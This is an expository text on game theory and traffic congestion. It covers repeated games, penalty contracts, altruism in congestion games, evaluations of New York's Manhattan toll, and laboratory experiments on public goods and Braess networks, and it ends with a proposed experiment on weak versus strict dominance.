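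In Berliant's example, 4 units of traffic pass through four pairs of parallel roads in sequence. In each pair, one road always takes 2 units of time, and the other, which is congestible, takes 1 unit of time per unit of traffic on it. At equilibrium, traffic divides evenly and the trip takes 8. If each commuter instead uses the congestible road in only one of the four pairs, traffic on each congestible road falls to 1 and everyone's trip takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. A commuter who used all four congestible roads would finish in 4. The threat of a permanent return to the equilibrium prevents this if δ is at least 3/4 and the others can see who is cheating.

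Berliant concludes that helping commuters reach a better equilibrium could improve their welfare at least as much as tolls. But drivers in a large city cannot watch one another. An authority could record every car's route with cameras, but it would then have the equipment to charge a toll.

Berliant also points to a fall in evening rush-hour speeds on a St. Louis highway during the three months before it closed in January 2008. Speeds would fall this way if cooperation among drivers collapsed as the known closing date approached, but seasonal changes in traffic could also explain the fall.

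### Contracts signed in advance

Players can agree before the game to penalise themselves for defecting. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes contracts for the n-player prisoner's dilemma under which anyone who defects loses some of their own payoff and nobody else receives it. The penalty must exceed the most a player could gain by defecting, whatever the others do.

Fligler illustrates this with two suspects. Each serves one year if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five if the other confesses. A contract that adds six years for confessing therefore makes silence dominant. Both suspects then stay silent, so neither serves the extra years.

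For the farmers, the largest value of d(k) is 2 dollars, so a 3-dollar penalty reduces it to −1. Full contribution is then also a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group can gain by deviating together, even if its members share the proceeds. If j farmers stop contributing, each saves 10 dollars, loses 8j dollars from the smaller harvest and pays the 3-dollar penalty. The net change for each is 7 − 8j dollars, which is negative for every j from 1 to 4.

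Paying the penalty to the other players can defeat its purpose, even though destroying it looks wasteful. In one of Fligler's three-player examples, each defector pays a penalty to another player, and everyone defecting remains an equilibrium because each defector receives somebody else's penalty and would lose that income by cooperating.

The players also have to be willing to sign. If the contract binds whoever signs it, Kim can refuse, let the other three contribute and earn 24 dollars instead of 22. Fligler's solution is for the contract to take effect only if everyone signs. The paper calls signing strictly dominant in that case, but in the usual sense of the term it is only weakly dominant, like contributing in the refund game that needs every contribution. Kim's signature raises her payoff from 0 to 22 dollars if the other three have signed, and makes no difference if any of them refuses.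 The possibility of small mistakes again rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs.

Fligler extends the contracts to public-goods games in which the group multiplies contributions by a factor a and divides the result equally among its n members. Fligler assumes that a is greater than n/2, so that any two players would gain by contributing together. The four farmers meet this condition, since 10 dollars of spending produces 32 dollars for the group, and 3.2 is more than 4/2. A group of 100 with the same multiplier would not. Fligler makes this assumption to keep cooperation worthwhile even when some players are unable to cooperate. It isn't needed to make contributing dominant in the full game, where any penalty above c − r, the cost of a contribution minus its private return, is enough.

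Such contracts work badly in the two-road game, where full cooperation is not the best outcome. A penalty above 1 for taking the fast road would send both Ann and Ben to the slow one, leaving the total cost at 4. Enforcement is a problem in any game, because someone outside the group must collect the penalties and make sure no player gets them back. Fligler suggests treating the penalty as a debt if a player cannot afford it, which also requires a court or other authority.

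### Concern for others

A player who cares about the group may cooperate without enforcement. Suppose each player gives other players' costs a fraction r of the weight they give their own. In the irrigation game, a contribution costs Kim a net 2 dollars and brings her neighbours 24 dollars in total, so d(k) becomes 2 − 24r. Contributing is strictly dominant if r exceeds 1/12, and not contributing remains strictly dominant if r is below 1/12.

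A driver who takes the fast road delays each of the 9 − k others on it by one unit, so d(k) = k − r(9 − k). If r is positive, d(0) is negative, so everyone taking the fast road is no longer an equilibrium. With r = 0.1, one driver takes the slow road and the social cost is 91. With r = 1, d(k) is 2k − 9, the same as under the variable toll, and the drivers split evenly between the two roads.

In *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, Milchtaich (2021) asks whether greater concern for others (a larger r) always lowers the social cost at equilibrium. With a continuum of users, it never raises the cost. In the continuum version of the two-road game, for example, the social cost falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0.78 at r = 0.5 and 0.75 at r = 1.

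With a finite number of players, greater concern for others can raise the social cost. In some games with identical players and linear costs, inefficient equilibria exist only when r, the degree of concern, is large. In Milchtaich's analysis, concern for others replaces Rosenthal's potential Φ with (1 − r)Φ + rC, where C is the social cost. Raising r shifts weight from Φ to C, so the social cost of the outcome that minimises this new potential cannot rise. But a finite game can also have equilibria that do not minimise the potential. Milchtaich identifies a condition on the combinations of resources open to the players that ensures every equilibrium does minimise it. In games that meet this condition, greater concern never raises the social cost, whatever the cost functions.

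Stability matters for the same reason. Milchtaich shows that more altruism can make an equilibrium worse only if the equilibrium is unstable. His definition of stability concerns whether players lose on average by switching to a nearby strategy. At stable equilibria, altruism has its normal effect. In one of his examples, two players can each split their traffic among several routes, and greater altruism raises both players' material payoffs at the stable equilibria but lowers them at the unstable ones.

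Concern for others can also make a bad equilibrium harder to leave. In the three-player game with efficient and wasteful routes, learning leads selfish players away from the wasteful equilibrium. But the first player to leave saves nothing and increases another player's cost by 1, so players with any concern for others strictly prefer to stay. With r = 0.1, a population that meets in random groups of three and learns by the replicator dynamics remains at the wasteful equilibrium if fewer than 2.3 per cent start on efficient routes. Even at r = 1, no player can reduce the total cost by moving alone, so the wasteful equilibrium remains and altruistic players would need to switch together to leave it.

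### New York's road charge

The best-documented recent test of a toll comes from New York City, which began charging vehicles to enter central Manhattan on January 5, 2025. Car drivers pay $9 a day to use most streets at or south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. At other times they pay $2.25. Unlike the ideal toll, the charge does not vary with actual traffic, covers only part of the road network, and lets a driver who has paid drive in the zone all day at no extra cost.

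The official evaluation is the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, whose bridge and tunnel agency runs the scheme. It finds that about 11 per cent fewer vehicles entered the area from January to October 2025 than would have without the toll. Average speeds there during charging hours were 4.6 per cent higher than in the same months of 2024. Morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by an average of 23 per cent. By the end of October, the toll had raised 468 million dollars in net revenue for public transport.

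The estimated reduction in traffic depends on an estimate of traffic without the toll. For this, the MTA adjusted counts of about 640,000 vehicles a day in October 2022 and October 2023 for the season and for weekends. This assumes that traffic would otherwise have stayed at its earlier level. The comparison of speeds with 2024 has no control group, so it cannot separate the toll's effect from other changes between the two years.

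The timing of trips is clearer evidence that drivers respond to the charge. On weekdays, the hour before 5 a.m. was the only one in which more vehicles entered than before the scheme. As soon as the full charge began at 5 a.m., entries dropped well below their pre-scheme level. A general change in the economy or in commuting would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break at that time.

In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) estimate that New York's toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. They used Google Maps data and a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other large American cities that predicts how New York's traffic would have developed without the toll. The effect fell from 15 per cent in the first four months to 10 per cent after that. They suggest that some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster.

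In theory, such a charge could slow traffic outside the zone if drivers divert there, or speed it up if they give up their trips. Cook and colleagues find that speeds also rose on roads that lead to the zone, with little sign of slower traffic elsewhere. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 per cent faster. Because these and other uncharged trips are so numerous, they account for most of the total benefit to drivers.

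Other data suggest a much smaller effect. In the Transportation Research Board's webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026), Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a budget watchdog, presented records showing that the average speed of taxi and ride-hailing trips within the zone rose only from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour between 2024 and 2025. This two-year comparison would understate the toll's benefit if traffic would otherwise have slowed. The synthetic control is better suited to isolating the toll's effect, provided that New York would have followed the same course as the other cities without the toll. Schmidt also noted that the MTA had stopped updating its comparison with the no-toll baseline after the first year, which will make later effects harder to track.

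Researchers disagree more sharply about air quality. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compares pollution with a forecast based partly on a highway site where the toll should not have affected traffic. It finds no significant effect in the zone, and Cook and colleagues find no detectable effect on fine particles either. But Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine-particle pollution in the zone fell about 13 per cent more than weather, regional trends and normal variation would predict.

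A 13 per cent reduction in pollution is difficult to attribute to the toll alone. According to the Health Department, vehicles produce only about 14 per cent of the city's fine-particle emissions, so removing 11 per cent of the traffic would cut total emissions by roughly 1.5 per cent. Traffic may account for a larger share of pollution in central Manhattan, but even if it caused all of it, an 11 per cent fall in traffic would not normally reduce pollution by 13 per cent.

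## Comparing the predictions with what people do

In laboratory experiments, researchers can fix the payoffs of a game and see whether people play the equilibrium. Participants usually earn real money that depends on everyone's choices, sit at separate computers and cannot talk to one another. The following predictions assume that participants want only money.

| Game | The cooperative choice is | Prediction |
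|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | strictly dominated | nobody contributes in any round |
| Braess network with 18 drivers | strictly dominated | everybody takes the new route |
| Two-road game | weakly dominated | at most one driver ends up on the slow road, and the decline is slower |
| Threshold good without a refund | not dominated | either nobody contributes or just enough people do |
| Threshold good with a refund | not dominated | just enough people contribute, if players allow for small mistakes |

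Each prediction assumes that players care only about the stated payoffs, pursue their aims without error, and correctly expect what the others will do. A contribution to a linear public good shows that one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. If Kim contributes because she gives her neighbours' income more than a twelfth of the weight she gives her own, that shows only that her goals differ from the stated payoffs.

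To count as evidence against equilibrium itself, a choice must defeat the player's own aims. Even a generous person makes a mistake by paying into a fund that cannot benefit anyone else. Someone who matches their neighbours' contributions also makes a mistake if they keep expecting large ones that never come. A failure to find any plausible set of aims that explains how the same people play different games would also count against the theory.

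### Contributions to linear public goods

In a typical experiment, each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. Each token in the group account pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one costs the contributor a net 0.6, whatever the others do. (In the irrigation game the corresponding return is 0.8.)

People contribute in public-goods experiments even when contributing is a dominated strategy. John Ledyard's 1995 survey found that groups typically start by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens and contribute less as the game is repeated. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found an average contribution of about 38 per cent. Some people usually still contribute in the last round, when doing so can't influence later play.

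As long as contributing is dominated, the size of the return should not affect how much people contribute. Mark Isaac and James Walker tested this in 1988 with groups of four and ten and returns of 0.3 and 0.75 per unit contributed. The table shows how much weight a player would have to give the others' earnings, relative to their own, for contributing to be worthwhile.

| Group size | Return per token | Net cost to the contributor | Benefit to the others | Weight needed |
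|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.75 | 0.04 |

At the low return, people contributed more in groups of ten than in groups of four. Contributions were highest at the high return, where group size made little difference. Careless mistakes could explain why people gave more at the high return, since a mistake costs less there, but they do not explain why the larger groups gave more at the low return, because a mistake costs 0.7 in both group sizes.

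In 1988, James Andreoni tested whether contributions decline over rounds because people learn that withholding pays more. He announced a surprise restart after ten rounds, using groups of five and a return of 0.5. Some participants stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round. After the restart, contributions returned to roughly their early level in the fixed groups but rose only briefly in the changing groups. People who had simply learned that withholding always pays more would have had no reason to start contributing again.

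In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr offered another explanation, conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. They asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. One member's answers then determined that person's actual contribution, so the answers had real consequences. Half the students were conditional cooperators, and about 30 per cent entered zero throughout, as a player who wanted only money would. In 2018, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 studies that used this method, with more than 7,000 participants, and classed about 60 per cent as conditional cooperators and about 20 per cent as free riders.

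Conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than others do, which is enough to produce a decline. If everyone contributed 90 per cent of the previous round's average, contributions that started at 50 per cent would fall to 19 per cent by the tenth round, without anyone learning about dominance. Contributions in this game also decline almost exponentially under the replicator dynamics, so an analyst cannot identify the process from the shape of the curve.

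### Paying to punish

In 2000, Fehr and Gächter let group members see one another's contributions after each round and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. Players who want only money would not pay to punish in the last round. By the same backward reasoning as for the farmers' last season, they would not punish in any earlier round either, so the predicted contribution is still zero.

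Participants did punish, mainly those who had contributed less than the others. In fixed groups, contributions rose over time, and in the last round more than four fifths of participants contributed everything they had. Even in groups that changed every round, where punishers would not benefit if the people they punished contributed more later, people punished and contributions were far higher than without punishment.

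Self-interest can explain why contributions rose, because low contributors earn more by contributing once they expect to lose more than 0.6 tokens for each token they withhold. But the punishment in the last round is hard to explain if people care only about money.

Punishment also destroys earnings, and in short experiments this loss can cancel the gain from higher contributions. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found in 2008 that groups benefited from punishment when the game lasted 50 rounds. In the same year, Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported that in some of the 16 cities they studied around the world, participants often punished people who had contributed a lot, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation.

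### Kindness or confusion

The experiments so far do not show how many contributors understood that they were giving up money. Andreoni (1995) tried to remove the motive for kindness by paying participants according to how their earnings ranked in the group. In the irrigation game, a contribution costs Kim a net 2 dollars and gives each neighbour 8 dollars, so it puts her 10 dollars further behind each of them. Under rank payment, nobody can help the group as a whole, and Andreoni attributed the remaining contributions to confusion. In another condition, he showed participants their ranks but paid them in the ordinary way, to separate the effect of the payments from the effect of seeing the ranks. On average, about 75 per cent of participants cooperated. Andreoni concluded that about half of these were confused about the incentives and that the other half understood them and chose to be kind.

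Another method is to replace the other group members with computers and tell the participant so, which means that contributions benefit no other person. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban did this in 2002 and likewise attributed about half of ordinary contributions to confusion. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West found that even when playing with computers, people contributed more if the computers' contributions were higher. This casts doubt on the classification of conditional cooperators, since many people who seem to be returning a favour may believe that matching the others earns them more money.

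Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) raised the return on contributions until full contribution was the dominant strategy. Many participants still held something back. This hurt both them and the group, so kindness cannot explain it. People who are unsure of the payoffs may avoid extreme choices, which looks like generosity when the equilibrium is zero contribution and like selfishness when it is full contribution.

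In 2022, Burton-Chellew found that contributions also jumped after a restart when people knew they were playing with computers. The jump disappeared when players could not see one another's contributions and so could not influence one another. These results suggest that confusion and attempts to encourage others to contribute can explain the restart effect without any concern for others' welfare.

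Some evidence suggests, however, that understanding the dilemma increases cooperation. In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of earlier experiments, Dawes (1980) suggested that people cooperate when they have thought the dilemma through and have reason to expect that others will cooperate too. In *Experiments with N-Person Social Traps I*, Anatol Rapoport (1988) had students, professionals, business people and others play several dilemmas once each. Participants who received full instructions, with warnings about the trap, avoided it more often. This result does not fit the idea that people cooperate only because they misunderstand, although the warnings may also have hinted at what the experimenter hoped to see.

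Field evidence also suggests that confusion does not explain all the cooperation seen in the experiments. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) classified members of Ethiopian forest-user groups by how they played a similar game. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time guarding them.

The computer experiments may overstate confusion if people treat a computer partner as a person out of habit. Even so, researchers using several methods have found substantial confusion. This is evidence against the equilibrium prediction, because concern for other people cannot justify giving money to a computer. People who understand the payoffs and still contribute show only that they want something besides money.

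### Threshold goods with and without refunds

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues tested their two explanations for withholding, the temptation to free ride and the fear of losing one's contribution. They gave 5 dollars to each person in groups of seven. All seven received 10 dollars if at least three of them, or five in some groups, gave up their money. One variant refunded contributions if the group fell short. In another, those who had withheld also had to pay if the group succeeded. The table gives the private gain from withholding under each rule, in dollars.

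| Rule | Group falls short even with this contribution | Exactly one more contribution needed | Enough others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| Refund on failure | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Everyone pays on success | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Neither choice is dominant under any of these rules. The refund should still help, because with a refund, small mistakes rule out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Under the rule that everyone pays on success, that equilibrium is strict, so small mistakes do not rule it out.

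The results were the opposite of the prediction. Contributions were clearly higher when everyone had to pay if the group succeeded, while the refund made little difference. Dawes and colleagues attributed this to what people expect of others. A refund makes it safer for others to contribute, so each person may decide that their own contribution is not needed. If everyone has to pay when the group succeeds, expecting others to contribute gives nobody a reason to withhold.

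Refunds can still raise contributions. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) let people choose how much to contribute over repeated rounds and found that refunds raised contributions when the threshold was high. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) reported a similar pattern. This fits the dominance analysis, in which a refund helps most when nearly everyone has to contribute. To predict what happens at lower thresholds, an analyst must account for how many others each person expects to contribute, as well as for small mistakes.

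### Drivers on a Braess network

Amnon Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested Braess's paradox with groups of 18 people. Each of two routes had one segment that cost 10 times its number of users and another that always cost 210. With nine people on each route, each person's cost was 90 + 210 = 300. Adding a free link opened a third route that used both variable-cost segments. If all 18 people took it, each person's cost was 180 + 180 = 360.

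The new route strictly dominates because it replaces a fixed 210 with at most 180. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which reproduces the human results for comparison with language models, calls the route weakly dominant, but the saving is always at least 30.

Each group played 40 rounds with the link and 40 without it. With the link open, an average of 14.8 of the 18 players took the new route. Without it, traffic divided almost exactly in half. The mean cost with the link, calculated from average traffic levels, was about 336, so the link raised costs by roughly three fifths of the predicted 60 units. The order in which groups played the two networks made no difference.

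Players moved to the new route slowly, and the number using it still varied from round to round. One reason may be that the incentive to switch shrinks as others switch. A driver who leaves an old route saves 190 units if only one other driver is on the segment they join, but 30 if all the others are. At the average traffic levels, the saving was about 37 units, or a tenth of the cost of the trip. Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms for 40 rounds, and these averaged just under 14 users on the new route, so the people were slightly closer to equilibrium than the algorithms.

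Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a larger network with four old routes and two links that created two new ones. In equilibrium with the links, six drivers take one new route and twelve take the other, at a cost of 240 each. Without the links, each driver's cost is 190. No route is dominant, because either new route is a bad choice if too many people take it. Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. After each round, players in half the groups learned how many people had taken each route, while players in the other half learned this only for their own route.

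In the fully informed groups, about 9 of the 18 players used the new routes in the first round and nearly 16 in the last. The table gives the average cost per trip, calculated from the reported earnings.

| Information after each round | First ten rounds with links | Last ten rounds with links | Last ten rounds without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 228 | 236 | 199 |
| Own route only | 223 | 235 | 195 |
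| Equilibrium | 240 | 240 | 190 |

Experience made the players worse off while the links were open. Full information did not help them cooperate either, since fully informed groups moved to the new routes sooner and groups with less information earned 11 per cent more while the links were open. Each group played the network without links second, so practice might explain part of the later improvement, but reversing the order in the 2009 experiment had no effect.

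About half of the players in the fully informed groups never used an old route in the last ten rounds, and a minority accounted for most of the remaining use. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that some of this minority may have been trying to signal to the others to follow. At equilibrium, an old route costs only 10 units more than a new one, so indifference or a taste for variety could also explain their choices. Someone who picked one of the six routes at random would choose an old one two thirds of the time, so the high use of old routes in the first round is not evidence of cooperation.

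The Braess results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people give others' earnings a fixed weight. In the four-person public-goods game with a return of 0.4, contributing requires a weight of at least 0.5. If eight of the 18 drivers in the 2009 network had a weight slightly above that, they would do best to spread over the two old routes, leaving ten drivers on the new one. The observed average was 14.8. Perhaps fewer drivers had such concerns, or they did not notice a benefit of 10 units to each of many strangers. Drivers may also be conditional cooperators, who have little reason to avoid the new route when they see most of the others using it. Having the same people play both games could help separate these explanations.

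Other networks produce similar results. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2007), in *Network Architecture and Traffic Flows*, found average traffic close to equilibrium in both Braess networks and networks like Pigou's two roads. When they improved a road in a Pigou network, drivers changed routes and undermined the initial gain. A simple model accounted for the main deviations from equilibrium by assuming that people repeat choices that have paid well.

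*The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities* (Mak, Seale and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which a road could also become cheaper as more people used it, as when passengers share the cost of a ride. Nine of ten groups reached the best equilibrium on the original network. After the experimenters added a link, many players moved to a new route, and the average cost rose by 37 per cent.

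People can also approach an equilibrium that no individual could easily work out. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) gave groups of 18 a network with eight overlapping routes. It has more than three billion pure equilibria, which differ only in who takes which route. Traffic still approached equilibrium levels early in the 50 rounds, whether players chose a whole route at the start or one segment at a time with current traffic information. The equilibrium was again inefficient. No player could have known in advance which equilibrium the group would play, so gradual adjustment explains the result better than deduction does.

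Traffic is less steady when neither road dominates. In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), groups of 18 chose between a main road and a side road. The average number of drivers on each road was close to equilibrium, but the numbers fluctuated until the end. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) describes similar oscillations in groups of 16 or 24 over at least 75 rounds. Both findings agree with the earlier result that drivers can overshoot only if each road is sometimes the better one.

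### Which equilibrium of the repeated game?

Players who meet every day could in theory sustain many outcomes besides the one-day equilibrium, and small groups sometimes do. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes experiments with a freeway and a side road in which groups of two or four people at first moved towards equal travel times. After many rounds, they often began to alternate between the roads, which was fair and gave everyone a lower average travel time. Groups of 18 in the Braess experiments instead moved towards the one-day equilibrium. A pair can recognise and copy a turn-taking pattern much more easily than a large group that sees only totals.

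Berliant looks for repeated-game behaviour among real commuters in the St. Louis data mentioned earlier, from the months before part of Interstate 64 closed. The authorities had announced the closure years in advance. If drivers were playing the one-day equilibrium, speeds should have stayed steady until shortly before the closure and then risen as people tried other routes. An earlier fall in speeds would suggest that drivers had been cooperating by leaving space on the highway.

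Evening speeds at a sensor near the eastern end of the closed section began to fall in early October, as the number of cars rose. Morning speeds fell by less. Berliant considers several other explanations, including accidents and weather. More accidents would have reduced the number of cars. Weather is a less likely cause because the worst winter weather in St. Louis usually comes later and a sensor at the western end showed no slowdown. A comparison with autumn 2006 would have helped rule out a seasonal pattern, but the St. Louis Cardinals' World Series win disrupted traffic that year.

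The western sensor is a weak control for an ordinary seasonal rise in traffic. Cars there were already moving at the speed limit, so a modest increase in their number might not have slowed them. Any increase in demand could also produce more cars at lower speeds. If cooperation had collapsed, the extra cars should have come from slower parallel roads, and traffic on those roads should have fallen by a similar amount. Berliant's two sensors were both on the highway, so they could not measure traffic on the parallel roads.

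The theory is also less clear than the prediction suggests, because the standard argument rules out cooperation from the beginning when the final day is known. Berliant therefore relies on modified models in which cooperation lasts until near the end. The drivers also kept commuting on other roads after the closure. Berliant calls the evidence preliminary. It is compatible with cooperation among the drivers but does not establish which equilibrium they were playing.

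### An experiment on weak and strict dominance

None of these experiments isolates the difference between weak and strict dominance. Anatol Rapoport included strong and weak versions of the many-player prisoner's dilemma, but his participants played each game only once, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperation declines more slowly in one version than in the other.

*Coöperatie in spelshows*, by van den Assem and van Dolder, reviews five studies of game shows that used variants of the prisoner's dilemma. One of these shows, the British *Golden Balls*, is another example of the weak version. Two finalists each chose to split or steal a jackpot. Stealing from someone who split won everything, but if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant who expected the other to steal therefore lost no money by splitting, so stealing only weakly dominated splitting. About half the contestants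 chose to split. Without a strict version played for similar stakes by similar people, we cannot tell how much of that was due to the tie in payoffs. The contestants also talked before choosing, and a large audience was watching.

The two-road game with ten drivers would allow a cleaner test. Raising the cost of the slow road from 10 to 11 would make the dominance strict, but it would also increase the private gain from defecting in every other case. The experimenter should instead raise the cost only for a driver who is alone on the slow road, which changes d(0) and leaves d(1) to d(9) as they were.

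| Cost to a lone driver on the slow road | d(0) | Dominance of the fast road | Drivers on the slow road in a pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | none | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | weak | 0 or 1 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | strict | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | strict | 0 |

The important comparison is between costs of 10 and 10.1, because the set of equilibria changes abruptly while the incentive hardly changes. If players respond mainly to the size of the incentive, they should behave nearly the same at these two costs and differ more when the lone driver's cost is 11. If the tie at 10 itself matters, a lone driver should stay on the slow road more often at 10 than at 10.1.

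Each group should play for at least a hundred rounds, because weak and strict dominance lead to similar play early on. Some groups should keep the same members, and others should change every round. In the fixed groups, the experimenter should record whether the same person stays on the slow road, since separate learning predicts that only the player who starts out most willing to use it will continue. In the changing groups, use of the slow road should decline slowly instead. A practice game against computers, in which players are told that nobody else receives money, would help identify those who misunderstand the payoffs. The experimenter would need many groups, because players in a group influence one another, so each group counts as a single observation.
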